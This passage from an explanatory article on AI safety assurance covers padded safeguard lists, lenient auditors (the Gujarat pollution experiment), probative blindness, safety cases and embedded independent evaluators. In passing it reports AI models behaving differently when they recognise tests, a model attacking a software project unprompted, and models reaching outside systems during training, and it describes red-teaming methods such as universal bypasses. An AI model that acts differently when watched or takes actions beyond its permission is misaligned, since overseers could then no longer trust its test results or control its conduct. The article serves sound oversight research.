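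2. Adding cheap items. Someone can write a policy in an afternoon. Provan (2020), in *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, uses "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that accumulate in the name of safety but may not make the work any safer. He thinks clutter can even increase risk by giving people negative attitudes to safety. This shows how cheap items build up, but it isn't a case of a company adding them to look good.
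3. Counting retired or optional features. The 2025 audit of Instagram provides a clear case, since Meta's list still included features that no longer existed and others that users had to find and switch on.
4. Using unskilled testers. At $20 an hour, 4,000 hours of red-teaming cost $80,000. At $200 an hour they cost $800,000, and the published number is the same. There seems to be no well-documented case of an AI developer choosing weak testers for this reason. Outsiders would struggle to spot one, because developers rarely describe their testers in detail.
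5. Choosing tests already passed. The developer could run 200 evaluations and publish the best 60. The nearest documented case concerns popularity, not safety. In a 2025 paper called *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, before releasing Llama 4. Companies could choose which scores to publish. If 27 versions were equally good and each score was typically off by 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.
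6. Buying lenient certificates. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites, of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised. TRUSTe settled the case. The economist Benjamin Edelman had earlier found that websites with its seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without. One explanation is that honest sites had less need of a seal.

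The best evidence about lenient certification comes from an experiment on pollution, in which researchers measured false reports and tested a way to reduce them.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The rules include several safeguards against cheating. Each audit team must have qualified members, get a new certificate every two years, and audit at most 15 factories a year. No audit firm can stay with one factory for more than three years in a row. An auditor that files false reports can lose its certificate.

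These safeguards didn't work well. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (nearly $500 at the time) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile factory, with three visits and laboratory tests, would have cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

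The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half of the factories to the new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- **Assignment.** The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, so a factory couldn't look for a lenient one.
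- **Payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- **Rechecks.** Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges could never be hired to audit these factories themselves.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average was still 45,000.

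To measure accuracy, the researchers compared each reading with the recheck:

gap = (auditor's reading − recheck reading) / standard deviation of recheck readings

The score is the average of two figures, the mean gap across water pollutants and the mean gap across air pollutants. A score of 0 means the auditor's readings matched the rechecks on average, and a score of 1 means they were one standard deviation too high. Under the old system, the readings were 0.30 standard deviations too low on average.

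Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some of the factories under the old system. For airborne particles, where the results were especially bad, auditors reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit, but 59% of the rechecks were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Auditors seem to have invented figures that showed compliance without looking suspiciously good.

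Across all pollutants, about 56% of rechecks under the old system were within the limits, while auditors reported that about 84% were. The new system cut this difference of 29 percentage points by about 80%, to roughly five points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully for the factories under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't fully explain the improvement.

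Pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that factories under the new system emitted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator also punished most severely. Better audits gave those factories a reason to clean up because the regulator was willing to act. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them.

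The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because higher pay alone would let auditors pocket the extra money, and rechecks alone would leave them wanting to please the factories that might hire them again. Some false reporting also continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the rechecks.

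Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries. AI audits differ from Gujarat's pollution audits because Gujarat had legal limits for each pollutant and standard ways to measure it, while AI regulators have set no maximum miss rate. But companies that want a certificate for their AI management system also usually choose and pay the certifier, which creates the same conflict of interest. A price too low to cover real testing would be a warning sign, as it was in Gujarat.

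### False assurance without cheating

Safety work can mislead people even when nobody lies. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activity that provides assurance where none is warranted ("probative" means tending to prove something). They find it in everyday safety work as well as in the history of accidents.

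A little probability theory shows how an honest activity can do this. The strength of a clean result depends on how much more often safe systems produce it than unsafe ones do:

strength = P(clean result | safe) / P(clean result | unsafe)

Suppose a review clears 95% of safe systems and 90% of unsafe ones. A safe system is then about 1.06 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, so someone who thought a system had a 50% chance of being safe should move to 51% after a clean review. If the review cleared only 10% of unsafe systems, a safe system would be 9.5 times as likely to pass, and the same person should move to 90%.

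The two reviews could take the same number of hours and produce equally thick reports, so a manager who sees only the reports may feel equally confident after either. Ten clean reviews of the weak kind, even if fully independent, would raise a 50% chance to only about 63%, but "ten successful reviews" sounds like overwhelming evidence.

Activities can also gain credibility from features that have little to do with what they detect. According to a companion paper, *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017), people have more confidence in an estimate of how likely an accident is when it comes from experts, when several experts contribute and when the experts follow a formal technique. The paper examines whether this added confidence is justified. An AI developer that invites 20 specialists to estimate the risk of misuse may get a better estimate than from one, but if none of them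 has seen the kind of misuse in question, they may all be guessing.

The Boeing 787 is a possible historical example. Before it entered service, Boeing estimated that its lithium-ion batteries would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In tests, Boeing found no sign that a short circuit in one battery cell would spread to the others. In January 2013 two batteries failed within about ten days, one of them in a parked aircraft at Boston, where the failure spread from cell to cell. The fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours by then. At Boeing's estimated rate, the chance of two or more failures in that many hours was about 1 in 20,000.

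American investigators concluded that Boeing had not designed for the worst effects of a short circuit inside a battery, and that the aviation regulator had missed this. In *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, a discussion among safety engineers, Bishop (2014) suggested that probative blindness "could well apply", describing it as people ignoring contrary evidence or not seeking it. Another engineer thought Boeing's team and the regulator had misunderstood what testing could show.

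The failures prove that the estimate was badly wrong, but they don't prove that a careful person could have known this at the time. The tests were real, and a worse result would presumably have changed the design. But a battery could pass them and still be dangerous on an aircraft, so passing was weaker evidence than it seemed.

### Rules that people follow without becoming safer

A company can have an impressive list of safeguards but little protection because of two different failures, which the sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished in 2012. An organisation may adopt a policy and not carry it out, or it may faithfully carry out a policy that does little for its intended purpose. Bromley and Powell argued that the second problem becomes more common as outsiders demand more proof that organisations follow their own rules.

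A failure of the first kind preceded the Piper Alpha disaster. An audit had recommended leaving the North Sea oil platform's fire pumps on automatic unless divers were working nearby. Five years later, in 1988, the pumps were on manual when the platform exploded, and staff couldn't reach the controls to start them. The disaster killed 167 people. *Why safety audits fail*, an article in the trade publication HSM, describes audit reports left in cupboards with the columns for deadlines and responsibilities still empty.

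HSM also mentions a fatal train crash in New Jersey in 2016. An earlier federal audit had called for emergency tools and working fire extinguishers on trains, and these were missing when the train crashed. But investigators blamed the crash on the driver's undiagnosed sleep apnoea, so following the audit's recommendations would not have prevented it.

The invented developer could carry out its policy against helping with malicious software without making its chatbot safer. If every employee completes yearly training on the policy, an auditor can confirm that the company carries it out. But the training may have no effect on whether the chatbot writes malicious software, because that depends on the model and its filters, and checking attendance more carefully won't reveal the problem.

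Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae looked for a similar gap in workplace safety by studying 327 corrective actions, the changes auditors asked organisations to make. In *Audit masquerade*, they argued that audits can provide comfort instead of treating serious safety problems. The Safety of Work, a podcast that interviewed Hutchinson, reports a weak connection between the audits and improvements in physical safety. An auditor who finds an unsigned form will usually get it signed, but the machine it describes may remain just as dangerous.

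Hutchinson told the podcast that some audits were poorly suited to exploring people's daily work and its risks. He also said audits can "fail silently". An audit that misses a serious hazard produces the same clean report as an audit of a safe workplace.

The study examined what auditors asked for, so it can't show how many injuries the actions prevented. Correcting a document can also be worthwhile, for instance if a missing instruction would have led someone to open the wrong valve. When asked whether audits improve safety, Hutchinson answered "Possibly, but it depends." That fits the mixed evidence on workplace certificates, some of which were associated with real reductions in injuries.

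Financial audits have a related problem. Audit Reform Lab, a British research group, found that three in four audit reports on companies that later went bankrupt did not warn that the company might fail. That miss rate is high, but like a filter's, it should be read alongside the false alarm rate, because an unnecessary warning can itself frighten lenders and help cause a collapse.

An industry can have many safety procedures and still have poor outcomes, but that doesn't prove the procedures are useless. RMIT's *Decluttering Safety* points out that construction employed 9% of Australian workers in 2023 but had 23% of work-related deaths, despite extensive safety systems. Building work is dangerous, and the share might be even higher without those systems. A better test of a particular procedure would compare similar building sites with and without it.

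Researchers seldom make such comparisons. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad, 2020) argues that industries often adopt ideas about safety before anyone has tested them, and that researchers then elaborate the ideas instead of checking whether they work. One of its main examples is surveys of "safety climate", meaning employees' shared views of how much their company values safety. After 40 years there were many ways to measure safety climate and many programmes to improve it, but little evidence about which ones prevented accidents.

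In the manifesto, the researchers criticize their own field and openly include opinion. The trials of surgical checklists and the studies of certified workplaces show that some people do test whether safety measures work. But if Rae and colleagues are broadly right, a company can follow standard practice in every respect and still not know whether it helps.

### Naming the bad result in advance

Before starting a safety activity, a team can write down what result would lower its confidence that the system is safe. If nobody can think of one, the activity can't provide evidence of safety, though it may have other uses.

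This follows from the rules of probability. A person's confidence before a test must equal the average of their possible confidence levels afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(safe) = P(safe | clean) × P(clean) + P(safe | bad) × P(bad)

Suppose a developer is 70% confident that its chatbot is safe and thinks a test has a 75% chance of giving a clean result. If a clean result would raise its confidence to 80%, a bad result would have to lower it to 40%, because 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7. If the developer plans to explain away any bad result and stay at 70%, a clean result must leave it at 70% too.

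Before starting 4,000 hours of red-teaming, the team might write that a universal bypass in the first 1,000 hours would delay the release. It could also set a maximum miss rate for each threat before running its evaluations. Counting the 12 policies is a weak test by comparison, because only a missing policy could lower confidence, and the developer already knows that none is missing.

A team can still cheat by naming a result that it knows will never occur, such as the chatbot giving complete bomb-making instructions in reply to "hello". The team should also ask how likely the named result would be if the system were unsafe. A manager could find out by quietly disabling one filter in a test version of the chatbot and seeing whether the red-teamers notice. If they report the usual clean result, their earlier clean results deserve less trust.

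If a review has approved all of the last 200 releases, perhaps all 200 were safe, or perhaps the reviewers approve everything. Evidence of problems in some of those releases would point to the second explanation, but the approval record alone doesn't show which is right.

### Whether measured rates can be gamed too

Companies can manipulate measurements too, which is the obvious objection to replacing counts with measured behaviour. The auditors in Gujarat manipulated theirs. They reported concentrations of specific pollutants, with units and legal limits, but many of the figures were false.

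A developer could manipulate a miss rate without inventing any figures. It could test the filter on easy requests, train it on the test questions or define a harmful answer so narrowly that few qualify. It could also make the chatbot refuse nearly everything. Some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test, so a low rate can be misleading even if the developer is honest.

Volkswagen did something similar deliberately. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company's diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. In ordinary driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. University researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

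Both frauds came to light because somebody repeated the measurement under conditions that the company didn't control. Rechecking works less well for counts, because an auditor who recounts a padded list of 20 filters will only confirm that the developer's number is true. If the auditor instead repeats a test with new harmful requests, they may find that the miss rate is 30% rather than 3%.

Several protections would make manipulation harder:

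- Someone the developer neither chooses nor pays should repeat a random sample of the tests. With a 20% chance of a recheck for each result, a developer that falsified ten results would have an 89% chance of facing at least one recheck, since 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.
- The testers should keep some harmful requests secret and replace them regularly, so that developers can't train on them.
- Developers should report false refusals next to the miss rate.
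- They should fix the list of tests and the pass marks in advance, and then publish every result, including those from versions they didn't release.
- Where privacy allows, testers should also measure how the system behaves in ordinary use, which is the equivalent of driving the car on a real road.

The Gujarat trial provides strong evidence that independent assignment and rechecks work as part of a package, although it took place in a different industry. The case for the other protections rests more on reasoning and individual examples. None of them is perfect; for example, secret tests can leak, and a developer may reasonably dispute an outsider's judgement of what is harmful.

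Rechecking an AI system is easier than rechecking a factory in one respect. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest rechecker can get different readings. If an AI developer keeps a copy of the tested model and filters and gives a rechecker access to it, the rechecker can send the same requests to the same system, repeating them many times if the answers vary.

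The cost would vary widely. Under the new system in Gujarat, auditors received about 21,000 rupees (roughly $420) more per audit than factories had reported paying, and the rechecks cost extra. Repeating expert red-teaming would cost far more. But much AI testing is automatic, and rerunning a random fifth of those tests should cost about a fifth as much as the full first run.

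## What does a safety case need in place of a list?

An independent recheck can confirm that a chatbot's filters miss 3% of harmful requests. Whether 3% is low enough depends on other facts, such as what the chatbot can do, who wants to misuse it and how much damage they could cause. A safety case brings these facts together in one argument.

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and offshore oil and gas operators have had to write them since 1992, four years after the Piper Alpha disaster. Six British industries used them by the time of *Safety Cases* (2024), an early report on using the method for AI. A UK Ministry of Defence standard, quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), requires a safety case's argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid".

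### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has four main parts:

- **Objective.** This is the claim the developer wants to defend. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as meaning that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.
- **Scope.** The developer states which version of the system it means, who will use it, and for how long the case applies. A case for the chatbot's app doesn't cover businesses that reach the same model without the filters.
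- **Argument.** The developer divides the main claim into smaller claims that people can check, and explains why the main claim follows from them.
- **Evidence.** This includes test results, records and expert judgement.

Lists of safeguards leave out the argument connecting evidence to a claim of safety, and so do some published templates for AI safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a template that places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A low score on a hacking test might support that claim, but the safety case also needs an explanation of why a model that fails the test couldn't help with a real attack.

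A defeater is a reason the argument could be wrong. Suppose the developer claims that its filters stop 95% of requests for malicious software, and cites a test on 1,000 requests. The claim would be in doubt if an outsider measured 60%. The evidence would be worthless if the developer had trained the filters on the same 1,000 requests. Even good evidence might not support the claim if every test request was in English and half the users write in other languages.

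The developer should look for defeaters, which are reasons the safety argument might be wrong, and try to rule each one out. Any that remain should stay in the document, where the person who approves the release can see them. The number of defeaters ruled out is no better a guide to safety than the number of filters, because a team could list fifty trivial ones and miss the one that matters.

### A worked safety case for misuse

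In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm without safeguards. The developer can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous, so it has to show that the safeguards keep the risk low. It mainly claims that the expected harm added by the assistant is below a threshold, which could be a number of deaths or an amount of financial damage per year.

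A safety case needs a **threat model**, which describes how the AI system could add serious risk. Experts develop it using tests of the system's capabilities. In the example, the only route they identify is helping novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. If the experts have overlooked another route, such as helping skilled groups, the rest of the safety case doesn't cover it.

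For the red-teaming, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps a novice would need help with. The people who build the safeguards don't see these requests. Testers then try to get the model to answer them. The developer records how long each tester takes and how many requests succeed, and scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give.

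The result is a curve for each tester, showing how many requests the tester got answered after a given amount of effort. Testers keep their accounts during the main test, but whenever the developer would have banned one, it adds the delay a ban would cause to that tester's total time. A different team measures that delay. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the period it tested.

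This works only if the testers are at least as capable as the novices and want to succeed. Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring contractors for their skill, paying them a bonus for defeating the safeguards, and replacing those who do much worse than the rest. The testers shouldn't own shares in the company, because they would then gain from a release.

The next step, the **uplift model**, converts effort into risk. "Uplift" is the harm the assistant adds to what people would have caused without it. The illustrative values below are for an invented chatbot that might help novices create malicious software, and don't come from Clymer and colleagues.

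- *a* is the number of attempts per year: 50.
- *D* is the average damage from a successful attempt: $20 million.
- *f*(*t*) describes how long people persist: 80% give up after 60 days and 20% after 120 days.
- p_none(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* days without the chatbot: 0.1% after 60 days and 0.5% after 120.
- p_pre(*t*) is the chance with an unprotected chatbot: 0.2% after 30 days, 2% after 60 and 6% after 120.
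- *Q* is the number of useful requests a novice would make per day to the unprotected chatbot: 3.
- E(*r*) is the extra time needed to get past the safeguards for *r* requests: *r*/3 days, or a third of a day each.

The added risk, U, is the difference between the expected damage with the protected chatbot and without any chatbot:

U = R_post − R_none

R_none = aD ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = aD ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

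Each integral is the average chance of success, weighted by how long people persist. (The published formula for R_none contains p_pre, which doesn't fit the definitions and is probably a misprint.) The remaining quantity, p_post, is the chance of success with the protected chatbot. It comes from the red-teaming results:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

With safeguards, a novice makes the same progress as with the unprotected chatbot, but takes longer. Without safeguards, 90 requests take 30 days. If safeguards add a third of a day to each request, the same 90 take 60 days. Someone who gives up after 60 days therefore has only the 0.2% chance of success that 30 days with the unprotected chatbot would have given. Clymer and colleagues treat the extra time as varying from person to person, but this example uses a fixed value to make the calculation easier to follow.

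| Situation | Chance of success, 60 days | Chance of success, 120 days | Weighted average | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.18% | $1.8 million |
| Unprotected chatbot | 2% | 6% | 2.8% | $28 million |
| Protected chatbot | 0.2% | 2% | 0.56% | $5.6 million |

The protected chatbot adds $3.8 million of expected damage a year, compared with $26.2 million for the unprotected one. If the threshold is $5 million, the developer can release the protected version.

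Of the seven inputs, only E(*r*) comes from testing the safeguards, and even that involves some judgement about bans and about how far to extend the curves. Experts estimate the other six: the number of attempts, the damage, people's persistence, the chance of success without AI, p_pre and *Q*. Capability tests help them estimate the last two.

These estimates can decide the result. If the experts expect 100 attempts a year instead of 50, the added damage doubles to $7.6 million and the chatbot fails, although the red-teaming results haven't changed. The formula also uses the same number of attempts with and without the chatbot. If the chatbot led more people to try, raising attempts from 50 to 100, the added damage would be $9.4 million.

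Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with very uncertain parameters. They list six assumptions behind it, "some of which are false", including that attempts are independent and that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. A developer can choose cautious values to compensate, but if it is cautious everywhere, it may restrict a harmless product. The model is still useful for identifying which uncertainties matter. If the result changes with the number of attempts, for example, the developer knows that more red-teaming won't settle the question.

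The developer keeps testing after releasing the assistant, because many more people can then look for weaknesses and share what they find. If the developer expects the risk to pass the threshold, it must improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month.

Clymer and colleagues simulated the release of a universal bypass that made the safeguards useless. The risk took three months to pass the threshold because novices needed time to make progress, so a one-month response would be quick enough in that simulation. It would be too slow for an attack that takes a few days, and they leave such threats as an open problem.

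Parts of the 2025 argument also need fresh evidence, including the claim that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Clymer and colleagues supported this claim partly by arguing that language models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing, and that the assistant couldn't cause large-scale harm on its own. A developer of a 2026 agent can't simply repeat these arguments, because Järviniemi and colleagues found that newer models often suspect they are being tested, and Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project without being asked.

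### The developer's list rewritten as claims

The invented developer can use its 12 policies, 5 filters, 4,000 hours of red-teaming and 60 evaluations as parts of an argument. The main claim is that over the next year the released chatbot will add less than $5 million in expected damage from malicious software made by novices, and no serious risk by any other route. The limits in the table are illustrative.

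| Item on the list | Claim it should support | Evidence needed | Result that would refute it | Event that would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 evaluations | Malicious software is the only area in which the unprotected chatbot gives dangerous help | Tests in every area of the threat model, with pass marks fixed in advance and a comparison with people working without the chatbot | A dangerous score in another area, such as biology | Retraining, new tools for the chatbot, or signs that it recognises tests |
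| 5 filters | Together the filters miss at most 5% of requests for malicious software and block at most 3% of harmless requests | A test of the complete product on requests its builders haven't seen | A joint miss rate of 8%, or a false refusal rate of 6%, in a large test | A change to a filter, the model or the way customers reach it |
| 4,000 hours of red-teaming | The safeguards add at least a third of a day to each harmful request | Every tester's times and successes, with testers at least as skilled and well equipped as the novices | A tester who finds a universal bypass in two days and then gets answers without delay | A newly published bypass, or better tools for attackers |
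| 12 policies | Staff stop releases that fail these tests, and fix or restrict the chatbot within a month of a warning | Release records and timed drills, with an outsider choosing which to inspect | A release that went ahead after a failed test, or a drill that took six weeks | A rewritten policy, or the loss of the team that carries it out |

Some of the original items don't support this claim. One of the five filters blocks swearing, which is unrelated to malicious software. If only two of the 12 policies govern releases and responses to warnings, the other ten don't support it either, although the company may need them for other reasons.

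The developer will probably find that some of its existing evidence is too weak. The system missed 3 of 100 harmful requests, but its true miss rate could be as high as 8.5%, so that test can't support a limit of 5%. If the developer tested 1,000 requests and the system missed 30, the interval would run from about 2% to 4.3%, which would support the limit. The 4,000 hours may be usable if the developer kept logs showing when each tester succeeded and at what.

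The uplift formula uses the testers' effort, not the filters' miss rate. The miss rate is still worth measuring because the developer can test it automatically after every update, whereas red-teaming takes weeks. A sudden rise in the miss rate would be a warning that the earlier estimate of effort no longer applies.

The claims also depend on one another. If an evaluation shows that the chatbot gives dangerous help with biology, the developer needs a new threat model and new red-teaming for that threat. A low miss rate for malicious software can't make up for the biology result.

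### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Companies have begun to adopt parts of this method. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI says it should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

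Unlike the misuse example, these guidelines address the danger that a model behaves badly during training, before any customer uses it, as OpenAI's models did when they reached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI wants the documentation to cover how the company trains the model to behave as intended, isolates it from other systems, and monitors what it does.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives more detail. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case must look for flaws in its argument, estimate the risk separately, and present both in a dissent report. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the training run.

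OpenAI also wants training to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Staff must have a plan ready for pausing all affected runs in case they discover something that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. Auditors should get enough access to check the argument. OpenAI was still introducing these practices internally when it published them.

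The dissent report is a search for defeaters, and because each senior reviewer has a veto, a critic has to persuade only one of them. But the critic and the reviewers all work for OpenAI, so the process depends on employees feeling able to disagree. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's oversight bodies a week after it fired them from their safety jobs. Wang had co-led its safety-case programme. The three argue that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work with outside experts. This is one side's account of a dispute, but if it is right, future dissent reports may be less frank.

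### Auditors and levels of assurance

A company's own reviewers may also miss things that an outsider would notice. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed in January that independent auditors use confidential information to check companies' safety claims. They want audits to cover the whole company, including its decision-making, its computer security and the models it uses only internally.

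The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can give. At AAL-1, roughly the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of frontier AI. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors have more access, rely less on the company's statements and take a broader view of its risks.

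AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Until then, even a favourable audit leaves some chance that the company hid a problem, and the audit's level gives readers a rough idea of how seriously to take that chance.

Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state its assumptions, and want its findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. If the developer changes a filter, readers should no longer rely on earlier results for it. This is safer than a certificate with a fixed expiry date, but it works only if somebody notices the change. Brundage and colleagues recommend automatic monitoring for parts of a system that change quickly.

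Auditors' independence is harder to arrange. The proposal includes rules to stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The Gujarat experiment supports both ideas. Several of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that assess AI companies and could benefit from more demand for audits, although that doesn't make the recommendations wrong.

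### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic was one of two companies that gave outsiders unusually close access in late 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, dated 15 October 2026, announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic says the arrangement should narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company know about its systems. The company also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

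*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR's six evaluators can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. But Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

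METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

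METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see where the gaps are, but they can't judge whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions. METR adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent evaluator might have reached a different view.

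In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay matters most when the safety case is for a release, because the public may read the criticism only after the model is in use.

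Even a heavily redacted assessment is better than one whose evidence no outsider has seen. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, but they no longer have to rely only on Anthropic's. A second assessor or a regulator with the same access could reduce the dependence on METR by repeating part of the work. A regulator could also receive the unredacted report, as Brundage and colleagues recommend in some cases.

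### How a safety case failed on the Nimrod

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, which had accepted it with help from the defence firm QinetiQ.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined that work in the Nimrod Review of 2009. He found that it had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, and that a careful safety case could have prevented the accident. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the task as documenting its safety. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", without making this clear to its customer.

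A safety case can therefore fail in the same way as a list. A company can write one with the right headings, evidence and signatures without anyone having tried to find out whether the system is dangerous. A safety case may be worse than a list, because a long technical argument looks more convincing and fewer people can check it.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but as shorter documents that the people responsible for the aircraft wrote themselves and could understand. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to focus attention on what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence later considered and rejected risk cases.

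The invented developer could guard against the same failure by asking a colleague to hide a known fault in a draft of the safety case, just as a manager might disable a filter to test the red-teamers. If three reviewers approve the draft without noticing the fault, the company should put little trust in their other approvals. OpenAI's dissent reports could help too, and it would be useful to check whether they ever lead to a change in a training run.

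### How AI safety cases depart from older practice

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and prestige of safety cases without enough of the method. Their main complaint is that in much of the AI work, researchers start with a finished model and ask whether it is safe to release. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of a project, use it to make design decisions, and keep it up to date until they retire the system.

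An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the case for its safety. A developer that only tests a finished chatbot and finds no problem hasn't explained why the chatbot should be safe. An earlier decision, such as leaving material on weapons out of the training data, might reduce the danger more than another filter would.

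This criticism applies only partly to Clymer and colleagues' misuse case. They start from a model that already has dangerous abilities, and most of their evidence comes from testing the safeguards around it. But they also require continuous testing after release and a plan for responding to new attacks. OpenAI's guidelines come closer to what Feakins and colleagues want, because they require an argument before training continues.

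The timing differs because engineers can often predict how changing a part will affect an engine, while AI developers are much less able to predict how changing the training data will affect a model. AI developers therefore have to rely more on testing the result. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from older industries may work poorly for AI. Their argument is strongest where developers understand the effect of an early decision.

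Another difference is when a developer may stop improving its system. In the misuse example, the risk only has to stay below a threshold. British safety law often requires companies to keep reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.

Suppose the invented developer could spend $100,000 a year on a change that cut the added damage from $3.8 million to $2 million. The $5 million threshold would allow it to leave the chatbot as it is, but the British principle would almost certainly require the change. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to reduce risk further where that is easy, but their formal claim doesn't require it.

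Feakins and colleagues also question the focus on catastrophes. Some AI safety cases cover only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. A chatbot that encourages users' delusions could meet the standard set by such a case while harming many people. A narrow case is reasonable if the developer says clearly what it leaves out, but calling the chatbot "safe" based on that case would be misleading.

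### Whether companies will write good ones

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI arrives soon. He also thinks the format harms people's reasoning, because a team writing a case for safety will look for support instead of finding out how large the risk is. He would prefer companies to focus on gathering evidence.

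Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case should itself involve gathering evidence about risk throughout development. That answers the objection to the method, but not Greenblatt's doubt about whether companies will use it properly. OpenAI's description of full safety cases as an aspiration suggests that this doubt was reasonable. So does Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally, because a safety case has little force if the company will continue development after the case fails.

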